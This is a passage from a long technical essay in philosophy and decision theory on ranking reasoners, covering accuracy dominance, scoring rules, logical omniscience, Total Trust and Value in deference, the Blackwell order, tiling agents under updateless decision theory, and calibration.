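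### Why dominance cannot rank coherent reasoners

The second half of the theorem severely limits the criterion. Let p and q be different coherent assignments, and let S(p, w) be the penalty for p in world w. Because the score is strictly proper,

> Σ p(w)·S(p, w) < Σ p(w)·S(q, w).

The weighted average of S(q, w) − S(p, w) is therefore positive, so the difference is positive in at least one world, and p does better than q there. The same argument with p and q exchanged gives a world where q does better than p, so neither dominates the other.

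The two coherent forecasts in the table illustrate this. Someone who holds (0.75, 0.75) gives no probability to rain that starts only after the morning. They expect a penalty of 0.375 for their own forecast and 0.42 for (0.6, 0.9). Someone who holds (0.6, 0.9) expects 0.33 for their own and 0.375 for (0.75, 0.75). The first forecast gets a lower penalty on a dry day or after a wet morning, and the second gets a lower penalty if the rain starts later.

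Coherence is a low standard. A person who gives "the moon is made of cheese" a credence of 0.999 and its negation 0.001 is coherent, and no astronomer's credences are closer to the truth in every possible world, because in some possible world the moon is made of cheese. A forecaster with better evidence can also do worse in a particular case. If a misleading satellite picture leads a forecaster to give rain a probability of 0.9 and the day stays dry, their Brier score is 0.81, which is worse than the 0.49 for a fixed forecast of 0.7.

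Dominance doesn't even rank every coherent reasoner above every incoherent one. A forecaster who is certain of a dry day coherently assigns (0, 0), but if it rains in the morning, that forecaster scores 2 and the incoherent one scores 0.205.

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raise a related problem about evidence. Suppose someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and gives heads a credence of 0.7 but tails 0.6. Under the Brier score, every assignment that dominates this one changes the credence in heads, even though that credence matched the evidence. The nearest coherent assignment is 0.55 for heads and 0.45 for tails. The sensible correction, 0.7 and 0.3, does not dominate the original, because its penalty if the coin lands tails is 0.98, compared with 0.65 for the original.

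A version of the argument by Pettigrew avoids this result by comparing expected scores under each possible chance function, instead of scores in each world. If the chance of heads is known to be 0.7, the expected scores are 0.42 for the sensible correction, 0.465 for the nearest coherent assignment and 0.51 for the original. This version can rank coherent reasoners, but only as far as the chances are known. When several chance functions remain possible, none of them dominates another, and neither does any mixture of them. A trustor who still wants a ranking has to weight the possibilities, for example with their own probabilities.

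The argument also assumes that a reasoner's credences don't influence the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mind-reader who makes X true for anyone who gives X a credence of 0.8 and not-X a credence of 0.1. For anyone else, the mind-reader makes X false if their credence in X is above one half, and true otherwise. The assignment (0.85, 0.15) dominates (0.8, 0.1), but switching to it raises a person's Brier score from 0.05 to 1.445. Joyce and Pettigrew accept that the argument doesn't apply in such cases. An adviser whose forecasts people act on may face a milder version of this problem.

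The reasoners must also have opinions about the same propositions. A person with credence 0.5 in both X and not-X has a total Brier score of 0.5, and can halve it by giving up either opinion. Using the average instead of the total would give a perfect score to a person whose only opinion is certainty in a tautology.

### Conditions on the score

Dropping strict propriety, which prevents coherent reasoners from dominating each other, may allow more rankings, but those rankings can be perverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* considers the absolute-value score, which adds up the absolute differences between credences and truth values. If exactly one of three propositions is true, a credence of one third in each gets a penalty of 4/3 in every world, while a credence of 0 in each always gets a penalty of 1, even though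 it amounts to denying all three. The incoherent assignment therefore dominates the coherent one. Cubing the differences doesn't work either, because someone whose credence is 0.8 would then expect to do best by announcing 2/3.

Joyce's defence of strict propriety starts from the claim that any coherent assignment of probabilities could give the objective chances. Someone who learned only that a particular assignment gave the chances ought to adopt it, so the correct measure of accuracy should not make another assignment look as good to them. Alan Hájek objects that some coherent assignments could not be chances, because they cover propositions that may have no chance. The objection seems especially strong for mathematics, since it's hard to say what the chance of a theorem would be.

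The philosopher Alexander Pruss develops John Norton's complaint that strict propriety unfairly favors coherent credences. The condition guarantees that people with coherent credences expect their own to score best, but it doesn't guarantee this for anyone else. Someone who doubts that credences should be coherent therefore has little reason to accept it. Pruss concludes that the accuracy arguments provide some evidence for coherence, but not very much. This seems fair, though it matters less to a trustor who already accepts the laws of probability and only wants to know what follows from them.

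Additivity, by contrast, is unnecessary. Pettigrew's announced proof without it had flaws, but Michael Nielsen later found a correct one, as did Pruss (2021) in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*. Without additivity, one has to check strict propriety for the score as a whole. Ben Levinstein points out that the importance of a proposition can depend on which world is actual. For example, facts about a particular person matter much more to you in worlds where you meet and fall in love with them. Suppose an error about X counts double if X is true. Someone with credence 0.5 in X then expects a weighted Brier penalty of 0.375 for announcing 0.5, but only 0.333 for announcing 2/3, so the score is no longer strictly proper and the dominance argument fails.

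Continuity can't simply be dropped. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, constructs a strictly proper score for two worlds that jumps when the probability of the first world falls below one half. Higher scores are better. A probability function that gives the first world a probability of at least one half scores at most about 0.707 in the second world, and any other probability function scores less than about 0.707 in the first. Suppose an incoherent assignment scores 1.2 in both worlds. Someone with coherent credences always expects their own to score at least 1.207, so they never prefer the incoherent assignment. But no coherent assignment scores as much as 1.2 in both worlds, so none dominates the incoherent one.

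Pruss finds the weakest condition that can replace continuity. Roughly, the condition is that the set of possible scores has no gap of this kind. Some discontinuous scores satisfy it, including one that adds a penalty for giving probability 0 to the actual world.

When there are infinitely many propositions, the second half of the theorem can fail. Kelley (2020), in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets*, considers an unknown whole number and the propositions "it is at least 0", "it is at least 1", "it is at least 2" and so on. Assigning credence 1/√(N + 1) to each proposition "it is at least N" is coherent. But whatever the number is, infinitely many of the propositions are false, and their penalties of 1/(N + 1) add up to infinity. Someone who is certain that the number is 0 has a penalty of only m if it is actually m, so this wild guess dominates the cautious, coherent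 assignment, with a lower penalty in every world.

The first half of the theorem holds in a slightly weaker form for a countably infinite list of propositions and a suitable score. For any incoherent assignment, some coherent one scores at least as well in every world and better in some. If the incoherent assignment has a finite penalty in every world, the coherent one scores better in every world. Sean Walsh restored both halves for a version of the Brier score with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which keep every total finite but mean that propositions far down the list hardly count. Kelley (2023), in *A Contextual Accuracy Dominance Argument for Probabilism*, notes that several impossibility results constrain any definition of accuracy for infinitely many credences.

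De Finetti also gave a betting argument for coherence, which for finite lists selects the same credences as the Brier score. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts*, show that the two criteria can disagree for infinite lists. De Finetti allowed the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive states to add up to less than 1, even when one of the states must occur. If a person with such probabilities sells a one-dollar ticket on every state at the price they consider fair, they collect less than a dollar and must pay out exactly one. Schervish and colleagues give conditions under which such forecasts are still not dominated by score.

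### Mathematics and the choice of worlds

If only logically possible worlds count, a reasoner must be logically omniscient to avoid being dominated. A mathematician who had a credence of 0.9 in 1902 that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite had a Brier score of 0.01 in every such world, while an omniscient reasoner would have scored 0. The omniscient reasoner therefore dominates anyone who is unsure about a mathematical question of this kind.

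With only one world, "closer to the truth in every world" means "closer to the truth". The criterion can then compare any two reasoners who have credences in the same mathematical sentences. But a trustor can use it only if they already know the answers, in which case they don't need an adviser.

For sentences that PA doesn't settle, the verdict also depends on what counts as a world. If PA is consistent, Con(PA) is true in the standard model, so a credence of 0.99 in Con(PA) dominates a credence of 0.01 when that model is the only world. If the non-standard models of PA count as well, neither credence dominates the other, because Con(PA) is false in some of those models.

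Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, accepts the mathematics but denies that it bears on rationality. Being certain of Fermat's Last Theorem is provably more accurate than being unsure, but certainty isn't rational for someone who knows of no proof. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, agrees that ordinary logical ignorance can be rational, and gives the example of a student still filling in the truth table for a difficult formula. He keeps the dominance argument but changes the worlds it uses.

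Pettigrew takes the idea from a 1967 paper by Ian Hacking. A world is personally possible for someone if they haven't yet ruled it out by observation, proof or any other thinking. Suppose a person has credences in three sentences A, B and C, and hasn't noticed that C is "A or B". All eight combinations of truth values are then personally possible, and nothing dominates any assignment of credences. Once they notice the connection, four combinations remain, and the credence in C must be at least as high as the credences in A and in B, and no higher than their sum.

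For example, suppose the person gives A, B and C the credences 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Credences of 0.4 for all three sentences have a lower Brier score in each of the four remaining worlds. If A and B are both true, they score 1.08 and the original credences score 1.10. They did not dominate the original credences while the person still allowed for a world with A and B true and C false, because in that world they score 0.88 and the original credences score 0.70.

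Dogramaci argues that a repair of this kind leaves no requirements. He is criticizing a similar view of Robbie Williams's, which uses the worlds that might be actual as far as the person is concerned. A student who has followed a correct proof but remains unsure of its conclusion can always say that, for them, the conclusion might still be false. Pettigrew replies that each person can still have sentences they must be certain of, even if no sentence is one that everyone must be certain of. For example, Pettigrew has proved (p → q) → (¬q → ¬p) many times and so has ruled out the worlds where it is false. If a lapse left him with a credence of 0.5 in it, he would violate the requirement to be certain of it.

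The reply works only if there is a way to tell which worlds a person has ruled out without looking at their credences. This is hard to specify for a human being but can be simple for a program. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, use a process that lists more proved sentences each day, and the open worlds on a given day are the truth assignments consistent with that day's list. They also point out that relaxing the laws of probability until a sentence is proved doesn't determine what its probability should be before then. For a distant digit of π that nobody can easily compute, a good reasoner should give "it is a 7" a probability of about 0.1, but 0.9 is equally undominated.

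The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that impossible worlds describe the problem correctly. When a chess player overlooks that a move allows an easy checkmate, no impossible situation, such as one where the opponent's bishop couldn't move, seems a plausible account of what they believed. Schwarz thinks that the player has the information but fails to access it. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, model this kind of failure by giving a single mind a family of credence functions, each for use in different conditions of choice. A reasoner then has no single set of credences to score, so comparing two reasoners requires first deciding which function each would use for which question.

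Adding worlds also makes it harder to recognise a better reasoner. When Cole presented his factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 in 1903, he was certain that the number is composite. A listener who had not yet multiplied the factors might have had a credence of one half. A world where the number is prime was still open to that listener, and in that world Cole's certainty has a worse Brier score (1) than the listener's credence (0.25). Judged by the worlds open to the listener, Cole was not the better reasoner on this question until the listener had multiplied the factors.

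## The view that a better reasoner is one you would let decide for you

Before checking Cole's factors in 1903, a listener could have thought it wise to let Cole bet for them on whether 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. That judgement depends on the listener's own probabilities for how Cole's opinions relate to the truth. Under those probabilities, Cole must do better than the listener on average, but he need not do better in every possible world.

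Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, build a general account on this idea. They hold that someone defers to an expert when, for any decision, they would rather use the expert's probabilities than their own. An "expert" can be a person, but also the objective chances or what a person's total evidence supports. The criterion is:

> B is better than A, by A's standards, if for every decision A expects to do at least as well using B's probabilities as using its own.

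The expert supplies only the probabilities. The trustor supplies the utilities, so the criterion doesn't cover an adviser who wants something different.

### Experts who doubt themselves

Philosophers have usually defined deference by a rule called Reflection. Let p be the trustor's probabilities, and let R be the expert's, whatever they turn out to be. If r is one particular probability function, the rule for every event A is:

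> Reflection: p(A | R = r) = r(A).

A trustor who learns that the expert gives rain a probability of 0.7 therefore gives it 0.7 too.

Reflection fails when experts are unsure of their own expertise. Suppose a patient wants to follow the better of two doctors, Adams and Baker, but doesn't know which is better. "The expert" means whichever of them is better. Adams gives a probability of 0.7 to "Adams is the better doctor", and Baker gives it 0.4. If the patient learns that the expert's opinions are Adams's, Reflection requires the patient to give that claim a probability of 0.7. But the patient has just learned that the claim is true, so the laws of probability require 1. Dorst and colleagues call an expert "modest" if the expert is unsure of being the expert. A coherent trustor who leaves open that the expert is modest cannot satisfy Reflection.

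Ned Hall, David Lewis and Adam Elga defended a repair, usually called New Reflection:

> New Reflection: p(A | R = r) = r(A | R = r).

The trustor now adopts what the expert would think after also learning who the expert is. Adams and the patient would then both be certain that Adams is the better doctor, which removes the contradiction.

However, New Reflection permits deference to experts who are reliably wrong. Suppose both doctors are too humble, and each thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the other is better.

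| | Expert's probability for Adams | Expert's probability for Baker |
|---|---|---|
| Adams is better | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Baker is better | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A patient who gives each doctor a probability of 0.5 of being the better one satisfies New Reflection, because both the patient and the expert would be certain of the answer once they learned who the expert was. The patient is then offered a bet that pays 1 for naming the better doctor and costs 1 for naming the other. The expert always names the worse doctor, so the patient expects to lose 1 by letting the expert bet, and to break even by naming either doctor. The expert's squared error about Adams is 0.64 whichever doctor is better, against 0.25 for the patient. Dorst and colleagues call such an expert an anti-expert.

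Modesty does not cause the trouble. If Adams would give "Adams is better" a probability of 0.9, and Baker would give "Baker is better" 0.8, the expert is still modest but now names the right doctor in both cases, so the patient should let the expert choose the bet.

### From decisions to estimates

A decision problem is a finite list of options, each with a utility in every possible world. The expert chooses an option with the highest expected utility by the expert's own probabilities. Dorst and colleagues define the condition they call Value as follows:

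> Value: in every decision problem, the trustor expects at least as much utility from the expert's choice as from any fixed option.

Reflection implies Value, and Value implies New Reflection. If New Reflection fails for some A and r, there is a price at which an expert with opinions r would buy a bet on A but the trustor, knowing R = r, would not. Value then fails for a bet at that price that is void unless R = r. When the trustor is certain that the expert isn't modest, the three conditions are equivalent.

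Checking Value directly would mean going through every possible decision. Dorst had earlier proposed a simpler test about propositions, called Trust. Suppose the trustor learns that B is true and that the expert's probability for A given B is at least t. Trust requires the trustor's probability for A to then be at least t. Dorst conjectured that Trust and Value were equivalent, but Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson found a counterexample using a computer.

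| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustor's probabilities | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Expert's probabilities in world 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Expert's probabilities in world 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Expert's probabilities in world 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Payoff of a bet | 29 | −3 | −13 |

Trust holds for every pair of propositions. For example, the expert gives world 1 a probability of at least 0.3 only in worlds 1 and 3. On learning that the expert's probability is at least 0.3, the trustor gives world 1 a probability of 0.17/0.44, or about 0.39. But the expert expects the bet to pay 6.9 in world 1, 0.3 in world 2 and 0.6 in world 3, so the expert accepts it in all three. The trustor expects it to lose 0.26 and would rather decline.

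The gap is easier to see if probability functions over three worlds are drawn as the points of a triangle, with one world at each corner. A threshold for the probability of a proposition cuts the triangle along a line parallel to a side, and a threshold for a conditional probability cuts it along a line through a corner. This bet breaks even along a line that is neither parallel to a side nor through a corner, with the trustor's function on one side and all three expert functions on the other.

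Total Trust covers every such line by using quantities instead of propositions. Let E_p(X) be the trustor's estimate (expected value) of a quantity X, and E_R(X) the expert's.

> Total Trust: E_p(X | E_R(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t.

In the three-world case, let X be the payoff of the bet and t be 0.3. The expert's estimate is at least 0.3 in every world, so the trustor gains no information from learning this, and the trustor's estimate stays at −0.26.

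A threshold suits modest experts better than an exact number does. A modest expert who learned that their own estimate of X was above the threshold would plausibly raise it, if they changed it at all. The new estimate would still be above the threshold, but it might no longer equal the number the trustor had heard.

Theorem 2.2 of the paper states that Total Trust and Value are equivalent if there are finitely many worlds. The proof that Value implies Total Trust is short. Suppose Total Trust fails, so that the trustor's estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, is some number a less than t. Suppose also that the expert must choose between X and a fixed payment that is above a and slightly below t. If the payment is close enough to t, the expert takes X exactly when their estimate is at least t. In those cases the trustor expects X to be worth less than the payment, so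 the trustor would rather always take the payment than let the expert choose, and Value fails.

For the other half, suppose that Total Trust holds but the trustor expects some fixed option O to do better than the expert's choices, S. Then O must also have a higher expected value than S under at least one of the probability functions the expert might have. Otherwise, Total Trust would require the trustor not to expect O to do better than S.

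Let M be the largest amount by which any possible expert function expects its own favourite option to beat S. M is positive. Let O* be the favourite option of the function that gives M. Any expert function that expects O* to beat S by at least M must also have O* as its favourite, because otherwise it would expect its own favourite to beat S by more than M. (This ignores ties, which Dorst and colleagues deal with separately.) In the worlds where the expert has such a function, S is O*, so the difference between them is 0. So when the trustor learns that the expert's estimate of the difference is at least M, the trustor's own estimate is 0, which contradicts Total Trust.

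Some experts don't deserve Total Trust from anyone. Suppose an expert's probabilities for three worlds are (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) in world 1, (3/8, 1/2, 1/8) in world 2 and (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) in world 3. A bet pays 5 in world 1, −1 in world 2 and −10 in world 3. The expert accepts the bet only in world 2, where it loses 1. If the expert's probabilities in world 2 are (5/16, 1/2, 3/16) instead, a trustor who gives each world a probability of 1/3 can totally trust the expert.

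The paper's Theorem 4.1 explains the difference. An expert function is "modestly informed" if it is a weighted average of the function obtained by conditioning it on being the expert's and the other functions to which it gives some probability of being the expert's. A trustor totally trusts an expert exactly when every function the expert might have is modestly informed and the trustor's own probabilities are an average of those functions. With (5/16, 1/2, 3/16), the required weights are 1/3 on certainty in world 2, 7/12 on the first function and 1/12 on the third. With (3/8, 1/2, 1/8), one weight would have to be negative.

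In the doctors' case, Adams would be certain of being the better doctor if free of self-doubt, while Baker gives this a probability of 0.8. Adams can acceptably move some or all of the way from 1 to 0.8. The overly humble Adams has moved past Baker's opinion, to 0.2.

### Accuracy under every score

A trustor can expect an expert's opinions to be more accurate on one measure and still have reason not to let the expert decide. Suppose the trustor gives three worlds the probabilities (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). The expert has the same opinions in world 3, but has (0.9, 0.1, 0) in worlds 1 and 2. The trustor expects the expert's Brier score to be at least as good as their own for every proposition. For world 1, for example, the trustor expects a penalty of 0.165 for the expert and 0.24 for their own opinion. In worlds 1 and 2, however, the expert would accept a bet that pays 15 in world 1 and loses 85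 otherwise. The trustor expects to lose 0.1 × 85 − 0.4 × 15 = 2.5 by letting the expert decide, and would do better to decline the bet.

Theorem 3.2 therefore uses every strictly proper score, including scores for estimates of quantities as well as probabilities of propositions. For any quantity X, a trustor totally trusts the expert about X if and only if the trustor expects the expert's estimate to be at least as accurate as their own under all such scores. (For trust about a single quantity, the condition has to hold for low estimates as well as high ones.)

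One of the two proofs that Dorst and colleagues give represents scores using decisions about whether to buy X at a price t. A wrong decision loses the difference between X and t, and a strictly proper score is a weighted sum of these losses over all prices. Suppose the trustor estimates X at 4 and the price is 6. The trustor wouldn't buy, but the expert would if their estimate is at least 6. Delegating does no harm if the trustor, given that the expert's estimate is at least 6, would also estimate X at 6 or more. This is Total Trust at the threshold 6. For prices below 4 the argument is reversed. If Total Trust holds at every price, the expert does at least as well whatever the weights. If it fails over some range, a score that puts nearly all its weight on that range will favour the trustor.

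In the three-world case, if a score gives prices between −0.1 and 0.1 a thousand times the weight of others, the trustor expects a penalty of 1.107 for the expert's estimate of the bet and 1.082 for their own, so they expect their own estimate to be more accurate. If only scores for propositions count, the trustor expects the expert to be more accurate even in this case. By a theorem of Levinstein's, expecting the expert to be more accurate on those scores is equivalent to a weaker condition than Total Trust.

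Joyce and Pettigrew have argued that the Brier score is the only right measure of accuracy. Dorst and colleagues take their own theorem as a reason to accept many measures, since this preserves the attractive idea that accuracy explains why we delegate. Someone with independent reasons to favor the Brier score can instead conclude that expecting an adviser to be more accurate does not always justify letting the adviser decide.

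*A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (Molinari 2023) gives a more direct proof for all quantities at once. It uses a measure of inaccuracy by the philosopher Jason Konek that treats a person's opinions as a disposition to accept or refuse every possible gamble. Accepting a losing gamble is an error, and so is refusing a winning one. A person's inaccuracy is a weighted sum, over all gambles, of the amounts at stake in these errors. Subtracting the trustor's inaccuracy from the expert's cancels every gamble on which they agree. Total Trust implies that the trustor expects the expert to do no worse on each gamble that remains. If Total Trust fails for one gamble, it also fails for all gambles close enough to it, and under a measure that weights those gambles heavily enough, the trustor expects to be more accurate than the expert.

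### Trust on one question

Most real experts deserve trust only on some questions. A patient may trust a doctor about a treatment but not about the weather. Total Trust and Value can be made local by limiting Total Trust to quantities that depend on the answer to a particular question, and Value to decisions whose outcomes depend on that answer. Dorst and colleagues prove that local Value implies local Total Trust, and conjecture the converse. They also find that on a single question Total Trust is weaker than Reflection, even when nobody doubts who the expert is.

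For example, a forecaster called Alice always gives rain a probability of 1, 0.75, 0.25 or 0. The trustor gives rain a probability of 0.4 and believes the following about Alice.

| Alice's probability of rain | Chance that she announces it | Trustor's probability of rain on hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0 |

When Alice announces 75 per cent, the trustor thinks she is slightly overconfident and adopts 70 per cent, which violates Reflection. But if the trustor learns only that Alice's probability is at least 0.75, the trustor's own probability is (0.06 + 0.21)/0.36 = 0.75, so Total Trust holds at that threshold. It also holds at the others.

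Suppose a bet pays 28 if it rains and loses 72 if it doesn't. The trustor would decline it and get 0. Alice accepts it when her probability of rain is 75 per cent or higher. The trustor expects to gain 1.68 from the occasions when she is certain of rain and to lose 0.60 from those when she announces 75 per cent, so letting her decide is worth 1.08. Hearing her probability and then deciding is worth 1.68, because the trustor would accept the bet only when she is certain. A trustor can therefore prefer an adviser's judgement to their own and still improve on it by using what they know about the adviser, which would be impossible under Reflection.

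### Free information and the Blackwell order

The gain from hearing Alice before deciding is an instance of a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Suppose someone can find out which of several exclusive events E is true before choosing an option. Let U be the utility of the option they choose. Then

> Σ p(E) · max E_p(U | E) ≥ max Σ p(E) · E_p(U | E),

where each maximum is over the options. On the right the person picks one option for all cases. On the left they can pick that option in each case or replace it with a better one. So a person who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence, as long as they update by conditional probability and looking doesn't change the utilities. Value extends the idea from one's own better-informed self to any expert.

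Good's theorem assumes that the person has a single probability function. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, considers people whose opinions are too indefinite to be represented by anything but a set of functions. In an example by the philosopher Roger White, Jack knows whether some claim C is true and is about to toss a fair coin. He writes whichever of "C" and "not C" is true on heads, and the other on tails. You know nothing about C, so the functions in your set give it every probability strictly between 0 and 1, but they all give heads a probability of 1/2. If you see the coin land with "C" up, it has landed heads exactly if C is true, so your probabilities for heads spread out over that whole range. The same happens if "not C" is up.

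Suppose you can bet on heads, winning $100 or losing $90. Before you look at the coin, the bet has positive expected value under every probability function in your set. After you look, its expected value is positive under some and negative under others, and popular decision rules for indefinite opinions then permit you to decline. They also permit you to pay a small sum beforehand not to look.

Molinari proposes a version of Total Trust for people with indefinite opinions, which are represented by sets of probability functions. Under Strong Total Trust, if you learn that a gamble has an expected gain under all of the expert's functions, then it has one under all of yours too. A weaker version requires only that the other side of the gamble doesn't have an expected gain under all of your functions. He proves that people with indefinite opinions always have Strong Total Trust in their better-informed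 selves, even though they may pay to avoid becoming better informed. The close connection between trusting someone and wanting them to decide therefore depends partly on having definite probabilities. Molinari's principles also correspond only to choices between two options, and he leaves open the case of decisions with more options.

The Blackwell order, which David Blackwell developed in the early 1950s, ranks one source of information above another if every decision-maker, whatever their prior probabilities and utilities, expects to do at least as well with the first as with the second. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when one can imitate the second source by adding random noise to the signals of the first. Among calibrated forecasters, this order is the same as the order of refinement.

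Many sources cannot be compared in this order. Suppose a yes-or-no question is equally likely to have either answer. A guesser always answers and is right 90 per cent of the time. A prover finds a proof of the correct answer 70 per cent of the time and otherwise says it has none. Someone who wants to name the right answer succeeds 90 per cent of the time with the guesser and 85 per cent with the prover, guessing when there is no proof. But if a right answer scores 1, a wrong one loses 20 and not acting scores 0, then acting on the guesser's answer is worse than not acting, while acting only on proofs scores 0.7 on average.

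Repeated attempts can settle which source ranks higher. If each source makes two independent attempts at the same question, the prover fails with probability 0.09. The guesser's two answers are both right with probability 0.81, both wrong with probability 0.01, and in conflict with probability 0.18. The guesser can be imitated using only the prover. When the prover fails, the imitation reports a conflict, which accounts for half of the conflicts needed. When the prover succeeds, the imitation randomly reports two right answers, two wrong answers or a conflict in the proportions 81 : 1 : 9. These reports have exactly the guesser's probabilities, so with two attempts the prover ranks above the guesser for every decision-maker. Xiaosheng Mu, Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz have worked out, for almost all pairs of sources about two hypotheses, when enough repetition produces this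 kind of order.

The Blackwell order measures how much a decision-maker can learn from a source, not how well the source would decide. In the example of the two overly humble doctors, anyone who hears that the better doctor gives Adams a probability of 0.2 can work out that Adams is the better doctor. The anti-expert is therefore a perfect source of information, at the top of the Blackwell order, even though its own bets always lose.

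### Having no wish to change the other reasoner

Dorst and colleagues consider only experts that obey the laws of probability and so have no doubts about mathematics. This leaves out a successor that is better only because it has computed for longer. Demski and colleagues start with agents that build successors, and by trust they mean having no wish to modify the trustee. If an agent's earlier stages trust its later ones in this sense, its properties "tile", meaning that they repeat over time.

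They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that updates on seeing heads keeps its money. Before the toss, it would want to modify itself into one that pays, because paying on heads is worth $45 on average. An updateless agent already pays, so it doesn't need to modify itself.

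In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations in one calculation. Demski and colleagues easily prove that this agent has no reason to modify itself if outcomes depend only on its outward behaviour. But it has already settled every later action, which goes against the Vingean principle. UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, without knowing exactly what it will do elsewhere, so it can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a green or red button twice, and can't remember its first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red, although it would do better to force itself to choose green both times.

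Theorem 2 in the paper removes such cases with an assumption that Demski and colleagues themselves call "bold and unjustifiable", because it amounts to the agent believing that its decisions are good. Theorem 3 replaces it with five narrower assumptions:

- Limited Self-Modification: a modifying action fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and the response it fixes is an ordinary action.
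- Fine-Grained Fairness: a modifying action is worth the same as its outwardly identical ordinary version, given that the agent would have made the fixed response anyway.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent values "the other response will be whatever my calculation ranks best" at least as highly as it values the best specific response.
- Action Coordination: the response that is best by itself is also best in combination with the agent's present action.
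- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though not of what it will do.

The proof compares a modification with the best ordinary action. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the modification is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action now and a specific response later. By Faith in Joint Argmax, that combination is worth no more than acting now and leaving the later response to the calculation. Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure imply that the agent already expects to do this. So the agent has nothing to gain from the modification.

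Faith in Joint Argmax has the same form as Value, with the agent's own calculation as the expert. It requires that leaving the choice to the calculation be worth at least as much as any fixed choice. Suppose an agent thinks a later move x would be worth 0.6 and a move y would be worth 0.8, but isn't sure which its calculation will select. If it gives each a probability of one half, it values the unknown move at 0.7 and would like to force y now. The assumption requires it to value the unknown move at 0.8 or more. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They consider the assumption too strong because the agent's estimate must be as good as if it had already done the calculation, which almost violates the Vingean principle.

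*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption by allowing the agent to undervalue its later choice by ε (0.1 in the example). The proof uses the assumption only once, so the error doesn't grow, and the agent prefers any modification by at most ε. For an agent that learns over many rounds, the paper shows that the average error tends to zero. Similar results cover errors about coordination and about the agent's own procedure.

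This is an improvement, but an average that tends to zero still allows large errors at rounds such as 10, 100 and 1,000, and a single permanent modification at one of them could lose the property that was meant to last. The argument also still assumes fairness and allows each modification to change only one response. In its simplest form, it assumes that the agent's response to one observation carries no information about its response to another. Without this assumption, the agent either might miss the best overall policy or has to keep trying every combination of actions forever, though less and less often, which an agent that acts only once can't do. The proof also assumes that the agent and its successor share one set of estimates, and leaves open the case where the successor has its own, as an adviser usually does.

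On his page for prospective students on the MATS research programme's website, Abram Demski describes moving from perfecting decision theory to studying when one logical inductor should trust another. A logical inductor is a computable process that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences. In this work, one inductor represents human progress in science and philosophy, and the other represents progress in AI.

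### Whose probabilities count

In all these accounts, the trustor's own probabilities determine whether a reasoner deserves trust. Suppose a farmer relies on an almanac that gives rain a probability of 0.9 on three quarters of days and 0.1 on the rest. The farmer believes that rain follows a forecast of 0.9 nine times in ten and a forecast of 0.1 once in ten. The farmer then satisfies Reflection and Total Trust towards the almanac about rain, and expects its forecasts to be more accurate than the farmer's own probability under every strictly proper score. In fact the almanac is worthless, because it rains on 40 per cent of days whatever the forecast.

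A daily bet pays 1 if it rains and costs 3 if it doesn't. The farmer's own probability of rain is 0.7, so without the almanac the farmer would decline. The farmer expects to gain 0.45 a day by letting the almanac decide, but actually loses 1.05 a day on average. If the farmer also believes that the official forecast is noise, the same criterion ranks the almanac above a good meteorologist.

The farmer has made no mistake in logic or probability, and a computer could correctly confirm from the farmer's numbers that Total Trust holds. The farmer is wrong about how often each source gives each forecast before wet and dry days. The Blackwell order doesn't depend on the farmer's prior probability of rain, but applying it requires knowing those frequencies.

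## The view that a better reasoner is better calibrated

The farmer who trusted the worthless almanac could have discovered the mistake by keeping a record, because it rained on 40 per cent of days whatever the forecast. A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give probability p occur a fraction p of the time.

Suppose a record covers t days. Let c be the forecast for a given day, and let ā(c) be the fraction of rainy days among all the days with that same forecast. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, define the calibration score as the average squared gap between them:

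> K = (1/t) · Σ (c − ā(c))², where the sum runs over the days.

A perfect score is 0, and the almanac scores 0.75 × (0.9 − 0.4)² + 0.25 × (0.1 − 0.4)² = 0.21. By this criterion, the reasoner with the lower score is better.

K is noisy when the record is short. Someone who correctly gives every day a 0.7 chance of rain has an expected K of 0.021 after 10 days and 0.00021 after 1,000. K also depends on how the forecasts are grouped. If a forecaster never repeats a number, every group contains a single day and K equals the Brier score, so statisticians usually round forecasts before comparing them with frequencies.

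A forecaster is calibrated in the limit if K tends to 0. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid uses a version that allows for forecasts that never repeat exactly. He takes all the days with a forecast close to some value, such as 0.3, and asks whether the long-run proportion of rainy days among them is close to 0.3.

### Taking a forecast at face value

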